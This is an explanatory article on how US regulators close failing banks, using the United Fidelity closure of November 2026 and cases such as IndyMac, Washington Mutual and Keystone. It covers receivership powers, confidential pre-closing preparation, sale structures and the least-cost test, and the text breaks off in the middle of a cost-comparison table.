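# FDIC weekend bank closures, and whether an AI developer could be taken over as fast

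## How a US bank is closed and who does it

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) is the US government agency that insures bank deposits and takes charge of insured banks when they fail. Congress set it up in 1933, after four years in which more than 9,000 financial institutions suspended operations and depositors lost heavily. The FDIC usually takes over a failed bank on a Friday evening, works on the accounts over the weekend and has the bank open again by Monday morning, often under another bank's name. The whole process of dealing with a failing bank, from the first notice to the sale or liquidation, is called resolution. Whether a government could take over a leading developer of artificial intelligence nearly as fast depends on what makes bank closures fast.

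On Friday 27 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the part of the US Treasury that licenses and supervises federally chartered banks, closed United Fidelity Bank of Evansville, Indiana. The bank had about $5.9 billion in assets, $5.4 billion in deposits and 22 branches in four states and the US Virgin Islands. The same evening the FDIC announced that First-Citizens Bank & Trust Company of Raleigh, North Carolina, would take on substantially all of the deposits and buy substantially all of the assets. According to the announcement, reprinted in The Highland County Press' *Indiana based United Fidelity Bank assets assumed by First-Citizens Bank*, branches that normally open on Saturdays would open the next day as First Citizens branches, and the others on Monday. In the meantime, depositors could write checks and use their cards. The FDIC put the cost to its Deposit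 Insurance Fund at $1.83 billion. Banks pay for the fund through quarterly premiums.

The failure of United Fidelity was the largest by assets of any US bank since Republic First Bank in 2024 (Associated Press, 2026) and the costliest since First Republic Bank in 2023 (McGreevy, 2026, *Feds shut down $6B bank in largest financial shuttering in 3 years*). It was also the seventh US bank failure of 2026, so handling it was still routine for the FDIC.

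### The weeks before the closure

The OCC had been dissatisfied with United Fidelity for three years. The fullest chronology, from the news and commentary website Freedom Bunker (2026), begins with an OCC consent order in October 2023. A consent order is a formal order that a bank accepts without a court fight. This one covered the bank's governance, lending, and management of liquidity and interest-rate risk. In June 2024 the bank's holding companies signed a binding agreement with the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago to support the bank.

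On paper, the bank collapsed in about one quarter. At the end of June 2026 it reported $16.7 million of noncurrent loans (roughly, loans on which the borrower has fallen well behind). At the end of September it reported $2.16 billion, out of about $3.05 billion in total loans, and nearly all of the bad loans were on apartment buildings. Lin (2026), in *How United Fidelity's affordable-housing bet became 2026's biggest bank failure*, describes the same jump, from almost no reported problems to 80 percent of the apartment loans in nonaccrual, the status in which a bank stops booking interest it no longer expects to collect. Buildings and tenants rarely change that much in three months, so much of the trouble probably predated the reports, though this is an inference.

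On 17 September, before the bank had filed those September figures, the OCC issued a prompt corrective action directive, an order under rules that require regulators to intervene more forcefully as a bank's capital shrinks. On 29 September the OCC replaced it with an amended directive that put the bank in the lowest category, "critically undercapitalized", and gave the board until 4 October to file a plan for restoring the bank's capital and another for selling enough new shares. The closure came 71 days after the first directive and 59 days after the second.

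These two dates come from a secondary account, Freedom Bunker, and do not appear in the FDIC's announcement. International Business Times Australia's *United Fidelity Bank Shut By Regulators In Largest US Bank Failure* noted that neither agency had published a detailed account of the bank's last months. Regulators normally publish a review after a loss of this size, which should settle the chronology. The review may also show when the OCC told the FDIC that the bank might fail, which matters more for the FDIC's own work than the other two dates.

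In the interval, the OCC restricted what the bank could do. It capped deposits at their 17 September level. The bank needed OCC approval to make, renew or extend a commercial loan, or to sell any asset worth more than $250,000. The OCC also banned bonuses for senior executives and transfers of assets to insiders, including people at the affiliated Pedcor companies. United Fidelity's directors still ran the bank in its last weeks, but they needed the regulator's permission for many of the decisions that could have made things worse or moved assets out of reach.

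Most banks that receive such orders are at an earlier stage. Campbell describes one in *Fed warns that Kansas bank ‘significantly undercapitalized’*: Small Business Bank, a lender near Kansas City with $73 million in assets, was one category above United Fidelity. The Federal Reserve gave it 30 days to issue new shares, arrange a sale or otherwise repair its capital. A bank that manages this stays open under its owners. Even if the FDIC is already looking for a buyer, the resolution ends if the bank finds new capital in time.

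### Who closes the bank and who takes it over

A bank's chartering authority, the state or federal regulator that licenses it, usually decides whether to close it. For United Fidelity, which had a federal charter, that was the OCC. For a state-chartered bank, it is a state regulator. United Fidelity had itself been the buyer in an earlier closure, when the Florida Office of Financial Regulation closed First City Bank of Florida in October 2020 (FDIC, *United Fidelity Bank, fsb, Evansville, Indiana, Assumes All of the Deposits*, 2020). First-Citizens was among the losing bidders.

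When the chartering authority closes a bank, it also appoints a receiver, the official body that takes over a failed firm to sell or liquidate it. Under the rules described in the FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook* (February 2025), the FDIC must be the receiver for an insured bank with a federal charter. For a state bank, the state regulator may offer the FDIC the appointment, and the FDIC may decline it. Since 1991 the FDIC has also been able to appoint itself, so a hesitant chartering authority cannot keep a failing bank open indefinitely. The FDIC can do this, for example, where a critically undercapitalized bank has no adequate plan to restore its capital, or where a bank has concealed its records.

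The FDIC also insures deposits, up to $250,000 per depositor, per bank and per ownership category (a joint account, for example, counts separately from a personal one). Anything above that limit is an uninsured deposit. Legally, the FDIC as insurer and the FDIC as receiver are two separate bodies with separate rights and duties, and American courts have long treated them that way. The insurer pays or protects the insured depositors, then takes their place as a creditor of the failed bank and shares gains and losses proportionally with the uninsured depositors. The agency running the takeover therefore has its own fund at risk, which gives it a strong reason to prepare early.

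### Too little capital, or too little cash

A bank's capital is what would be left for its owners if it sold everything at the stated values and paid all its debts. It is the cushion for losses. When it is gone, further losses fall on depositors or on the insurer, and the law therefore forces the regulators to act before it reaches zero. The trigger is a ratio:

tangible equity ÷ total assets ≤ 2.0 percent

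A bank is critically undercapitalized when its tangible equity is at or below 2% of its total assets, or about $118 million for a bank with $5.9 billion in assets. Tangible equity is capital without items such as goodwill, which nobody could sell to repay depositors. The regulator must generally close a critically undercapitalized bank within 90 days. If United Fidelity's 90 days ran from the directive of 29 September, they would have ended on 28 December, so the OCC acted about a month before the deadline.

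This is hard to reconcile with the equity Freedom Bunker reports for United Fidelity at the end of September, $389.7 million, which is about 6.6 percent of the bank's assets and more than three times the trigger. For the bank to have reached the trigger, about $270 million of that equity would have to have been intangible items. Alternatively, the OCC may have stopped believing the values in the bank's books, and the FDIC's later estimate gives that explanation some support. If a bank reports $390 million of positive equity and its failure costs the insurer $1.83 billion, its assets must have been worth something like $2.2 billion less than stated, leaving aside the costs of the receivership and the low prices of a forced sale. First Citizens also priced the assets below their stated value, taking on $4.5 billion of deposits and $3.1 billion of loans, at a discount of $2.6 billion.

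A bank can also fail with its capital apparently intact, because it runs out of cash. Depositors may ask for their money today, but the bank has lent most of it out for years. If enough of them ask at once, the bank has to sell assets in a hurry or stop paying. No ratio starts a 90-day clock in such a case. The FDIC says a resolution after a capital failure usually takes 90 days or less, from preparation to closing, and warns that a liquidity failure like this shortens it significantly. At Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, the regulators had about a day. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, has warned of an "agentic bank run", in which withdrawals could cause a crisis within minutes.

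The two kinds of failure overlap in practice. The September directives against United Fidelity were about capital, but the ground the OCC gave in November was mostly about cash. It said the bank was in an unsafe or unsound condition and was likely to be unable to meet its obligations or its depositors' demands. At the First National Bank of Lindsay, a $108 million Oklahoma bank closed in October 2024, examiners had found false records and signs of fraud, and the bank's assets were worth less than its obligations, according to the OCC's *US Office Of The Comptroller Of The Currency Appoints Receiver*. A regulator thus has several grounds to choose from and does not have to wait for the last day of the capital timetable. Everyone involved, including the FDIC's planners, can still use the timetable to estimate roughly how long they have.

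### Why a weekend

The law sets a deadline for closing a bank, but closing on a Friday is a matter of practice, so the reasons for it must lie in the work. When a bank closes, FDIC staff take custody of its premises, records, loans and other assets. They post notices and inform the banks that exchanged payments with it. Then they bring the books up to the moment of closure by entering unrecorded activity, posting it to the general ledger and checking that every account balances. If there is a buyer, they split the balance sheet between what the buyer has acquired and what the receiver keeps. All of this is easier when the branches are shut and much of the payment traffic between banks has paused.

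The other likely reason is that depositors may queue to withdraw their money if a bank has publicly failed and has no visible successor. A Friday evening closure leaves few business hours in which a queue could form. The public is also not told of a closure in advance, according to a notice on United Fidelity's website quoted by Mint (2026), which helps prevent a queue from forming earlier.

The weekend only partly explains how quickly a bank can change hands, though. Some of United Fidelity's branches were due to open on Saturday, which left a single night for the change of owner, and the cards worked throughout. This was possible because the deal was already in place. In the FDIC's standard procedure, bids come in one to two weeks before the closing, if time allows, and the buyer signs the documents before the chartering authority closes the bank.

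### What the receiver may do at once

When the FDIC is appointed receiver, it acquires the rights and powers of the failed bank and of its shareholders, officers and directors, so it doesn't need the approval of the board or shareholders to act. It can collect what borrowers owe the bank, sell or preserve the bank's property, and carry on any of its functions.

The FDIC can also transfer assets and debts to another bank without the consent of any other agency, any court or any party with contractual rights. In an ordinary company sale, getting consent can take months because lenders, landlords and suppliers often have contracts that allow them to object to a new owner. The FDIC can ignore such objections on the night of the closure. If no buyer is ready, it can charter a temporary bank, called a bridge bank, and move the business there. It may also repudiate contracts it finds burdensome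 within a reasonable time, typically 180 days.

The third element is freedom from supervision. A bankruptcy trustee works under a judge, who decides which claims on the firm are valid. The FDIC as receiver decides that itself, and anyone who misses its filing deadline loses their claim. No other federal or state agency may direct it, and courts may not order it to stop and can review its decisions only in limited circumstances. However, bankruptcy halts lawsuits against a company automatically, while the FDIC has to request a pause, which can last up to 90 days. People who think the receiver has wronged them can file claims, but only after the branches are operating under a new name. The receiver pays depositors before general creditors, and shareholders last.

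A conservator, by contrast, runs a bank that stays open under its usual regulators, and aims to restore it to financial health. The FDIC has rarely served as a conservator.

### Legal control and working control

All these powers amount to legal control, the right to give orders in a firm's name. Working control is the ability to get the firm's staff and computers to carry out those orders. An appointment transfers legal control immediately, but it does not by itself provide access to locked servers or ensure that employees come to work on Saturday.

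At United Fidelity, control of the bank changed faster than the systems that handled its accounts. The FDIC had legal control as soon as it was appointed on Friday, and First Citizens then acquired the deposits and assets. But the FDIC told customers to keep using their existing branches until First Citizens had completed "systems changes", because First Citizens' other branches could not yet process their accounts. The FDIC did not say when the changes would be finished.

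This does little harm in a bank, because for the first few days the new owner mostly wants the old staff and computers to keep clearing checks, accepting loan payments and handing out cash. The FDIC plans on the staff's help, and its closing staff's listed tasks include working with the failed bank's employees. The FDIC also collects information about a bank's computer systems at the start of a resolution, while the old management is still in charge.

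## Preparing a closure in secret

When the FDIC takes over a bank on a Friday evening, its staff have usually been preparing for weeks with the bank's help. The bank's executives hand over loan and deposit files, valuation firms estimate what the loans are worth, and other banks study the figures and bid. All of these people know that the bank will probably fail, but its depositors generally don't, and if they found out they could make it fail sooner by withdrawing their money.

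### From the first warning to the sealed bids

The FDIC does some of the groundwork before any particular bank is failing. Its inspector general, who audits the agency independently of its management, described this work in *The FDIC's Resolution Planning Process* (2013). The FDIC's supervisors send the staff who handle failures a list of the banks they expect to fail. At each visit to a bank, they also update a file showing where the accounting records are, who services the loans, which contracts matter and who is suing the bank. Supervisors may consult the failure staff before choosing a remedy for a troubled bank, in case the remedy would make a later receivership harder.

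Formal work begins when the chartering authority warns the FDIC that a bank may fail. This warning used to be a "failing bank letter", according to the FDIC's *The Resolutions Process*, a handbook chapter written when deposit insurance was capped at $100,000. The FDIC could in principle start earlier. But according to *Bank Resolutions and Receiverships*, a chapter of its history of the 2008–2013 banking crisis, it rarely collects the detailed data it needs for a sale until the bank is critically undercapitalized. The law allows 90 days for closing such a bank, so the FDIC has roughly that long to sell it. Private companies almost never buy one another that fast, and they can nearly always call off the sale if they dislike the price.

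The FDIC's first contact with the bank, in the older handbook's sequence, is with the chief executive. The planners discuss logistics and how far senior managers will take part. They also ask for the loan and deposit data, which may be held by an outside firm that processes the bank's accounts. At this stage the FDIC asks for access and does not simply take it. Its procedures in 2005 told supervisors to seek the bank's consent before the failure staff came in, as the FDIC Office of Inspector General reported in *DRR’s Pre-Closing Planning Process* (2005). (DRR is the Division of Resolutions and Receiverships, which handles most failures.)

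The FDIC then sends staff to visit the bank. The older handbook put the visiting team at 5 to 15 specialists. The current handbook mentions only "one or more representatives", and electronic loan files probably explain much of the difference. The visitors are only part of the team. By 2013 the full team included marketing staff in Dallas, analysts in Washington who evaluated the bids, lawyers who drafted the sale agreement, and computer specialists who downloaded the bank's records and wrote an overview of its data processing. Other specialists estimated how much of the deposits was uninsured. Investigators looked for legal claims that the FDIC might later bring against the bank's directors and officers. The rest of the team needed help from these same people, so they can't have cooperated out of goodwill alone.

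FDIC representatives also meet the board of directors. They explain the process and ask for a board resolution that lets approved bidders inspect the bank on site if necessary. A board has little to gain by refusing, because the chartering authority can close the bank either way and a refusal would only leave the bidders worse informed.

While this is going on, the FDIC has to work out what the bank's assets would fetch if it liquidated them. There is no time to examine every loan, so valuers work from samples. They sort the loans by type, such as home mortgages or business loans, and the older handbook then splits each type into loans that borrowers are repaying and loans that they are not. From each group the valuers draw a sample and estimate what each sampled loan would bring in, after the costs of collecting it. They then apply the result to the whole group:

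estimated value of a group = book value of the group × (estimated value of the sample ÷ book value of the sample)

Suppose a bank has $200 million of business loans in good standing. The valuers sample loans with a book value of $20 million and estimate that the sample would sell for $17 million. That is 85% of book value, so they value the whole group at $170 million. Today the FDIC typically hires outside specialists for this work, who estimate both what the assets would bring in an immediate sale and what the FDIC would recover by holding them to maturity.

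The method depends on accurate bank records. The FDIC's staff and contractors generally do not read the loan documents closely, leaving that to the bidders. Officials told the inspector general in 2013 that a close reading by the FDIC would be neither practical nor worth the cost.

Approved bidders review a failing bank's records mostly through a virtual data room, which is a secure website. It holds the general ledger, the loan and deposit files, the bank's contracts and information on its operations, along with the draft sale documents and the bidding rules. The FDIC removes personal and proprietary details, gives every bidder the same material and alerts them when it adds something. Before the internet, bidders came to a meeting and took away a paper package. Some still visit the bank, for example when there isn't time to scan the paper loan files but there is time for several bidders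 to inspect them on site. During these visits, they may be able to question a senior executive.

The quality of the data room affects the cost of the failure. *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (2025), an FDIC speech at a conference of European resolution authorities, describes an "uncertainty premium," meaning that bidders who know less offer less and the insurance fund pays the difference. Nearly all the banks the FDIC had consulted stressed the importance of complete and timely data rooms. They also asked for items a bank already has on file, such as internal risk reports and current cash figures.

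The FDIC draws up a list of banks to invite based on their size, capital, location and regulatory rating, then asks each bank's own regulators whether it may bid. If the failing bank is minority-owned, other minority-owned banks get a two-week head start when the timetable allows. Private investors can bid for the whole bank only if they have the money and are already obtaining a bank charter. The 2025 speaker thought the criteria were too restrictive for large failures, where few banks are big enough to buy and the cost of finding no buyer is high. The FDIC planned to start testing, in January 2026, a way to approve non-bank bidders in advance.

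The auditors in 2005 reconstructed the timetable of one real failure, a small bank that they called Institution C:

| Days after the first notice (approximate) | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 | Valuation team starts work in the bank |
| 39 | Valuation team finishes |
| 44 | Website for bidders opens |
| 57 | Bidders begin to inspect the records |
| 81 | FDIC completes the sale of the failed bank |

Nearly half of the time went to learning what the bank owned. The sale came about 24 days after the bidders began their inspection. If they submitted sealed bids one to two weeks before the closing, as the FDIC prefers, they had about 10 to 17 days to value a bank.

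The FDIC doesn't know who will buy the bank, or whether anyone will, until the bids arrive. Bidders that seemed eager may drop out, and the winner may be one that had seemed lukewarm. After comparing the bids by cost, the FDIC checks with the winner's regulator and meets with the chartering authority and the buyer to plan the closing logistics.

Large banks take longer to prepare for. *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024), a report by the FDIC Office of Inspector General, describes a model timeline that the FDIC drew up before 2023 for banks with $100 billion or more in assets. It began 540 days before failure with a "watch" phase, in which staff were to update their plans and consider how the bank might fail. Heightened monitoring started at 270 days and included the first steps towards a sale. The last 90 days were the "runway", the FDIC's word for the final preparation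 phase between the warning that a bank may fail and its closure. Staff were to use this time to compare the costs of the options and prepare the documents for a bridge bank. The three large banks that failed in 2023 had runways of one, two and four days.

### The plan for the closing

While one group of staff looks for a buyer, another prepares to take over the building. The FDIC assigns the bank a closing team with two leaders. The receiver-in-charge speaks for the receivership and deals with the buyer. The closing manager runs the operation and is the main contact for the failed bank's employees. Together they write the strategic resolution plan, the operating guide for the closing.

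Much of the plan consists of a history of the bank, schedules of its assets and debts, an analysis of its loans, an estimate of its uninsured deposits and a strategy for selling the bank. The rest deals with taking control. It covers how the team will take over the head office and each branch, and who will staff the closing. It identifies the bank's data centre, its website and the outside firms that run its technology. It also covers physical security, records, press relations and legal support.

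The FDIC's planners then list what could go wrong on the weekend, using a checklist that covers bad weather, theft, injuries, awkward geography, uncertainty within their own team and the cost to the insurance fund. They describe a response to each serious risk. A committee reviews the plan if the bank has more than $250 million in assets, is minority-owned or is unusual in some other way. The plan normally stays in use for up to 90 days after the failure, until a business plan for the receivership replaces it.

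In 2013 the inspector general's staff read 15 of these plans, including three for bridge banks, and concluded that they captured each bank's particular risks. The sample was not statistical, and the auditors checked how the process was designed without testing whether the closings had followed the plans.

Nearly all the information in a closure plan comes from the bank, its suppliers or its regulators. Without these sources, an FDIC team could still find the branches on a map, but it would know much less about the data centre.

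### Who knows, and what keeps them quiet

The FDIC used to hesitate to prepare much before a bank failed because, according to the older handbook, it feared that the work would set off a run. It now prepares in advance but keeps the bank's status confidential.

Secrecy also matters because most of the banks the FDIC prepares to close survive. In 2003 and 2004 the failure staff spent time on 38 troubled banks, and only seven of them failed. The auditors looked at two of the survivors. The owners of one found a buyer less than three months after the formal notice, when the FDIC was already showing the bank to bidders. The fate of the other depended on whether a federal agency would honour certain loan guarantees. The FDIC's supervisors had warned the failure staff about that bank almost seven months before the formal notice, and it eventually found new money. If the public had learned of the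 preparations, either bank might have lost its depositors before the rescue was complete.

The public may well know that a bank is in trouble, because banks' quarterly figures are public and newspapers report regulators' orders, as they did when the Federal Reserve told the small Kansas lender to raise capital. The FDIC keeps secret its preparations for a sale, the closing date and the bidders' names.

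A fairly large group knows some or all of this. It includes the bank's directors and senior managers, and probably the employees who pull the data and notice the visitors. The chartering authority knows, as do the regulators of every potential bidder, because they have to approve the list of bidders. The bidders also know, as do the valuation firm and often the company that processes the bank's accounts. A third-party vendor hosts the data room.

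Most of these people are formally bound to confidentiality. Bidders must sign a confidentiality agreement before they can open the data room. Under federal rules, examination findings belong to the regulators, and a bank may not publish them without permission. *Other Significant Issues*, another chapter of the older handbook, describes how the FDIC has let reporters watch a resolution and closing on condition that they sign confidentiality agreements covering anything they see about the bank or its borrowers.

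A confidentiality agreement offers limited protection, because a single sentence to a journalist could start a run and the person who leaked it might never be found. Self-interest probably does much to keep people quiet. The bank's managers still hope for a rescue, and a run would end that hope. A bidder wants to buy the deposits, so it loses if customers withdraw them, and it will need its regulator's approval for this purchase and for later ones. Valuation firms want the next contract. A bank that has dropped out of the bidding has less reason to stay silent, since it could try to win over the failing bank's customers, but it will also need its regulator's approval in the future.

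For large banks, the FDIC has begun to get some of the preparation done before a bank is in trouble, when secrecy isn't needed. It requires them to file resolution plans, and since April 2025 it has placed more emphasis on whether a bank could set up a data room quickly. If every large bank has to prepare for its own sale, depositors can't tell from the preparation which one is failing.

### IndyMac and Washington Mutual

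The best-known case of public alarm before a closure began with a politician. On 26 June 2008 Charles Schumer, a senator from New York, published a letter to federal regulators in which he raised the possibility that IndyMac, a large California savings bank, might collapse. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which then licensed federal savings banks, said that depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion over the next 11 business days. It closed IndyMac on Friday 11 July and called the run that followed the letter the immediate cause. Schumer replied that the agency had failed to supervise the bank. (The FDIC's history gives the date of failure as 8 July, a Tuesday, which appears to be a slip.)

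Schumer was a public official giving his opinion of a bank. He had not leaked the FDIC's plans, and no confidentiality agreement could have bound him. His letter mainly left the FDIC with less time. The agency had no buyer on the day of the closure and did not complete the resolution until 2009.

The letter is a poor explanation for the size of the loss. IndyMac cost the insurance fund $12.4 billion, which made it the most expensive failure in the FDIC's history up to then. The FDIC believes its losses depend more on a bank's condition and the quality of its assets than on how the agency markets the bank. IndyMac had presumably lost most of that money on its loans before depositors began lining up at its branches.

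Washington Mutual, the largest US savings bank, failed on Thursday, 25 September 2008, with $307 billion in assets. Its failure remains the largest of any bank in US history. The Office of Thrift Supervision reported that depositors had withdrawn $16.7 billion since 15 September, the day the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. Regulators are usually said to have closed the bank before the weekend because they feared another day of withdrawals and because word of the sale was getting out.

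JPMorgan Chase bought the bank that evening, and the branches opened under its ownership on Friday morning. If the usual explanation is right, the FDIC could not wait for the weekend because the closure was becoming hard to keep secret. Unlike IndyMac, the bank had a buyer ready to sign, so even the largest failure on record could change hands overnight, although merging the two banks' systems took far longer.

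### When the bank hides its records

During these preparations, the bank's managers cooperate with the FDIC, or at least don't work against it, unless they have been falsifying the books. The First National Bank of Keystone, in a small West Virginia town, was one of the most admired community banks in the country before it failed. In August 1999, examiners discovered that about half of the assets on its books had been sold, according to American Banker's *One Year Later Fallout from Keystone Failure Continues*. The OCC accused bank officials of falsifying documents to make it appear that outside firms were merely servicing $515 million of loans. The bank's auditors had earlier told the OCC that its balance sheet was the most accurate in three years.

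The OCC closed Keystone on 1 September 1999, a Wednesday. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2000) put the expected loss at more than $700 million, for a bank that reported assets of just over $1 billion. The FDIC had foreseen some risk and asked in early 1998 to take part in the examinations, but the OCC at first refused. Under a 2010 agreement among the regulators, the FDIC can now arrange a special examination of a bank that another agency supervises.

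Even after the closure, the FDIC lacked some of the bank's records. On 15 October, six weeks later, FBI agents raided a senior vice president's ranch and dug up enough bank documents to fill 370 boxes. Someone had buried them in a ditch 100 feet long and 10 feet deep and sown grass on top, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Federal Probe Digs for Clues in Keystone Case*. The receiver had been legally entitled to all of these documents since its appointment, but it did not know where they were.

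Ameribank took over Keystone's operations and $135 million of locally held deposits, the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported. The town lost $465,000 from its municipal budget and laid off six of its 15 employees.

In 2024, examiners found false records at the First National Bank of Lindsay, an Oklahoma bank about a tenth of Keystone's size. The FDIC had a buyer on the day the bank closed, but the buyer took only the insured deposits. Depositors with more than the insured amount at first received half of the excess. A bank with false records can evidently still reopen under a new name after a weekend, because ordinary insured accounts are easy to move and a buyer can take them without trusting the rest of the books.

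Fraud is common enough to matter for planning. Four of the seven banks that failed in 2003 and 2004 did so because of fraud-related problems. The FDIC says it has far fewer than 90 days to prepare in such cases, and sometimes it must close the bank at once. Managers who are hiding something have a strong incentive to use a warning to destroy or move evidence, so the preparation that works best with an honest bank is the riskiest kind when fraud is involved.

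### What the inspector general found

The FDIC's auditors have examined its preparations several times, and their verdict depends heavily on the size of the bank. In 2005 they called the planning adequate and made no recommendations. They had closely examined only three institutions, with combined assets of about $166 million, and had left out fraud cases, which made up more than half of the failures in the period. They noted that the division handling failures was cutting and reorganizing its staff and might need to rethink its controls. The FDIC knew it could be short of staff if many banks failed at once but accepted the risk because this seemed unlikely, and 489 banks then failed between 2008 and 2013.

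The 2013 evaluation was also favourable. By then the staff had had several years of constant practice, and the auditors again made no recommendations.

After the failures of 2023, however, the FDIC Office of Inspector General concluded that the FDIC's readiness to resolve large banks, those with $100 billion or more in assets, had not been "sufficiently mature". The guidance for these resolutions was still in draft, and most of it was about six months old. It contained 35 unfinished items that staff had marked as high priority. One was how to prepare and launch the bidders' inspection of a large bank, although another division of the FDIC already had instructions on the subject. The guide to managing a resolution did not mention the receiver-in-charge or the closing manager. At the end of February 2023, days before the first of the failures, 28 of the 97 positions in the branch that plans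 these resolutions were vacant.

Some of the preparation let the FDIC set up two bridge banks quickly. The FDIC and the OCC had already updated the documents for chartering a bridge bank, and the FDIC had a programme for finding chief executives.

The inspector general made 11 recommendations in *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks*, and the FDIC promised to complete its response by 30 June 2026. That month, the inspector general's web page for the report still listed one as unimplemented, the recommendation for a committee to track whether the agency has the staff and technology it needs.

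Technology may be the hardest of these gaps to close. In 2022 FDIC staff identified 15 significant weaknesses in their technology for large failures. For example, the agency's procedures for securing a failed bank's computer systems would not scale up to a large bank. The weaknesses remained when the banks failed in 2023, and the FDIC handled the failures partly by using the banks' own systems and staff. It offered retention packages to thousands of employees.

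## Choosing what will open on Monday

When the bidding for a failing bank closes, the FDIC has sealed offers and its own estimate of what a liquidation would bring in. It uses these to decide whether customers will find another bank, a temporary bank, or a closed bank and a payment from the FDIC on Monday morning. The decision is mostly a comparison of costs, because the law generally requires the FDIC to choose the option that costs its insurance fund least. But it can only choose an option that it can have ready by Friday, and each one needs different preparation.

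The FDIC decides which deals to offer before it invites bidders. According to its current handbook, it looks at what the bank owns and owes, how well borrowers are repaying, how much cash is left and how attractive the deposits would be to a buyer in that area. It also considers signs of fraud, trouble with the computer systems and the time available. It usually offers several kinds of deal at once because that brings in more bids.

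### Selling the bank

The FDIC most often arranges a purchase and assumption, a sale in which a healthy bank buys a failed bank's assets and takes on its deposits. These sales differ mainly in how many of the assets the buyer purchases.

In a whole-bank sale the buyer takes essentially everything "as is", at a discount to book value. The FDIC pays the buyer enough cash to cover the gap between the bank's assets and its liabilities. Because the loans and deposits move together, the FDIC needs little money after that. It also needs fewer staff than in other sales, since it keeps few assets to manage. A few items always stay with the receiver, such as legal claims against the bank's former directors. By Friday the FDIC must have a signed agreement and the cash. On Monday depositors and most borrowers are customers of the buyer.

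In a basic sale, the buyer takes the deposits but generally only the cash and easily sold securities, and the receiver keeps the loans. This suits a buyer that wants the customers but doubts the quality of the loans. It also requires far more cash from the FDIC. If a buyer takes on $900 million of deposits and only $200 million of assets, the FDIC has to hand over roughly $700 million, less whatever the buyer pays for the deposits. Depositors notice no difference on Monday, while borrowers owe the receiver until it sells their loans. The FDIC can keep fewer loans by sorting them into pools of similar loans and letting bidders bid on each pool they want.

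A third form, shared loss, deals with loans that nobody can value with confidence. A cautious bidder assumes the worst about such loans and offers little for them. Under a shared-loss agreement, the FDIC absorbs part of the later losses on specified assets. The two sides sign the agreement at the closing, according to the FDIC's *Shared Loss*. During the 2008–2013 crisis, buyers accepted 20 percent or more of the credit losses, depending on their bids. With an 80/20 split, a buyer that loses $10 million on covered loans gets $8 million back from the FDIC.

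Sharing losses leaves the FDIC with much of the risk, though it may bring better bids, and the FDIC pays less if the loans recover. But both sides face years of paperwork, and many smaller healthy banks lack experience with bad loans. By Friday the FDIC needs everything that a whole-bank sale requires, plus an agreed list of the covered assets and the terms for sharing losses on them. Customers see the same thing as in a whole-bank sale.

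In a whole-bank or basic sale, the buyer may take all the deposits or only the insured ones. The FDIC arranged an insured-only sale on 1 May 2026, when Georgia's banking regulator closed Community Bank and Trust – West Georgia, in LaGrange. Anchor Bank of Florida took substantially all the insured deposits and some of the assets. About $27 million of the failed bank's $268 million in deposits was uninsured (American Banker, *Georgia lender's demise marks second bank fails this year*, 2026). The three branches reopened under Anchor, and depositors automatically became its customers, with access to their insured money (Orrick, *FDIC oversees deposit transfer after Georgia regulator takes possession of state-chartered bank*, 2026).

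If the buyer takes only the insured deposits, a customer with more than the insured amount has a claim on the receivership for the rest. The FDIC may pay part of that claim soon after the closing as an "advance dividend", based on the pre-closing valuation of the assets. An insured-only sale takes more work on the deposit records, because someone has to add up each customer's accounts by ownership category and split off whatever exceeds the limit before the branches open. If the buyer takes all the deposits, an estimate of the uninsured total is enough to choose the deal.

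The FDIC can also sell a bank in pieces, with different buyers taking different groups of branches, but it rarely has the time. The Resolution Trust Corporation, which Congress created in 1989 to clean up the savings and loan crisis, could do this more easily because it ran the failed institutions as conservator before selling them and so controlled their deposit and loan systems. The FDIC normally sells a bank while it is still open under its old management, so it can split up the branches only if the systems are easy to separate and there is enough time to prepare.

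### When nobody buys

If no bid arrives, or none would cost the FDIC less than a liquidation, or there is no time for an auction, the FDIC can pay the depositors directly. In a straight payout, it works out how much of each customer's money is insured and pays that amount, generally on the next business day. By Friday it needs deposit records good enough to calculate those amounts, and the money to pay them. On Monday the bank is closed. Customers have their insured money, or will shortly, but they need to find another bank and redirect their wages and bill payments.

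The FDIC can soften this by paying a nearby bank to act as its agent. The agent pays out the insured amounts or, if a customer prefers, opens a new account. The FDIC needs the agent's agreement and the deposit records by Friday so that it can send customers to a working bank on Monday.

In another form of payout, the FDIC organizes a Deposit Insurance National Bank, a new national bank with limited powers and no capital, which the OCC charters. It takes only the insured deposits and gives customers time to move them while direct deposits and automatic payments continue. The law allows it to operate for up to two years, but the FDIC has run most for only 30 to 45 days. This kind of bank is a reasonable choice where customers would struggle to find another bank quickly. The FDIC must have the charter, the deposit records and a way to run the accounts ready by Friday. On Monday customers can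 reach their insured money, but the rest of the failed bank's business is in liquidation.

A bridge bank, by contrast, keeps the failed bank's business going. The FDIC uses one mainly for large or complicated banks that are worth selling but that it hasn't had time to sell. It can operate the bridge bank for two years and extend that by one year up to three times.

A bridge bank takes the most preparation. The FDIC needs a charter from the OCC, a new board of directors and people to fill the senior executive posts. The old board must leave, along with any executives who contributed to the failure. The FDIC must also decide which assets and deposits to transfer to the bridge bank, and show that using one would cost its fund less than liquidation. If it does all this by Friday, customers find their bank open on Monday, with largely the same staff and computers. The new board runs the bridge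 bank day to day, but the FDIC's board decides how it will end, for example through a sale or a merger.

Because of these fallbacks, regulators don't have to postpone a closure if the auction fails. A payout doesn't require a buyer. It may be unpleasant for customers and expensive for the fund, but the FDIC can enter the weekend knowing that insured depositors will get their money.

### The least-cost test

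The FDIC must choose the resolution that costs its insurance fund least, a rule called the least-cost test. It estimates the cost of liquidating the bank and the cost of accepting each bid, then compares them in present value. For each estimate, it starts with the book value of the bank's assets and subtracts the losses it expects on them. For assets that a bidder would buy, it subtracts the bidder's discount instead of its own loss estimate. It then adds any premium the bidder offers for the deposits, and subtracts its own expenses and everything the bank owes.

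Suppose a bank has assets with a book value of $1,000 million and deposits of $900 million, of which $840 million is insured. It has no other debts. The FDIC expects to get $800 million for the assets in a liquidation and to spend $20 million carrying it out. A buyer offers to take the assets at a discount of $190 million and to pay a premium of 1 percent of whatever deposits it takes on. The FDIC would spend $5 million on a sale.

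| Millions of dollars | Liquidation | Sale with all deposits | Sale with insured deposits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value received for assets | 800 | 810 | 810 |
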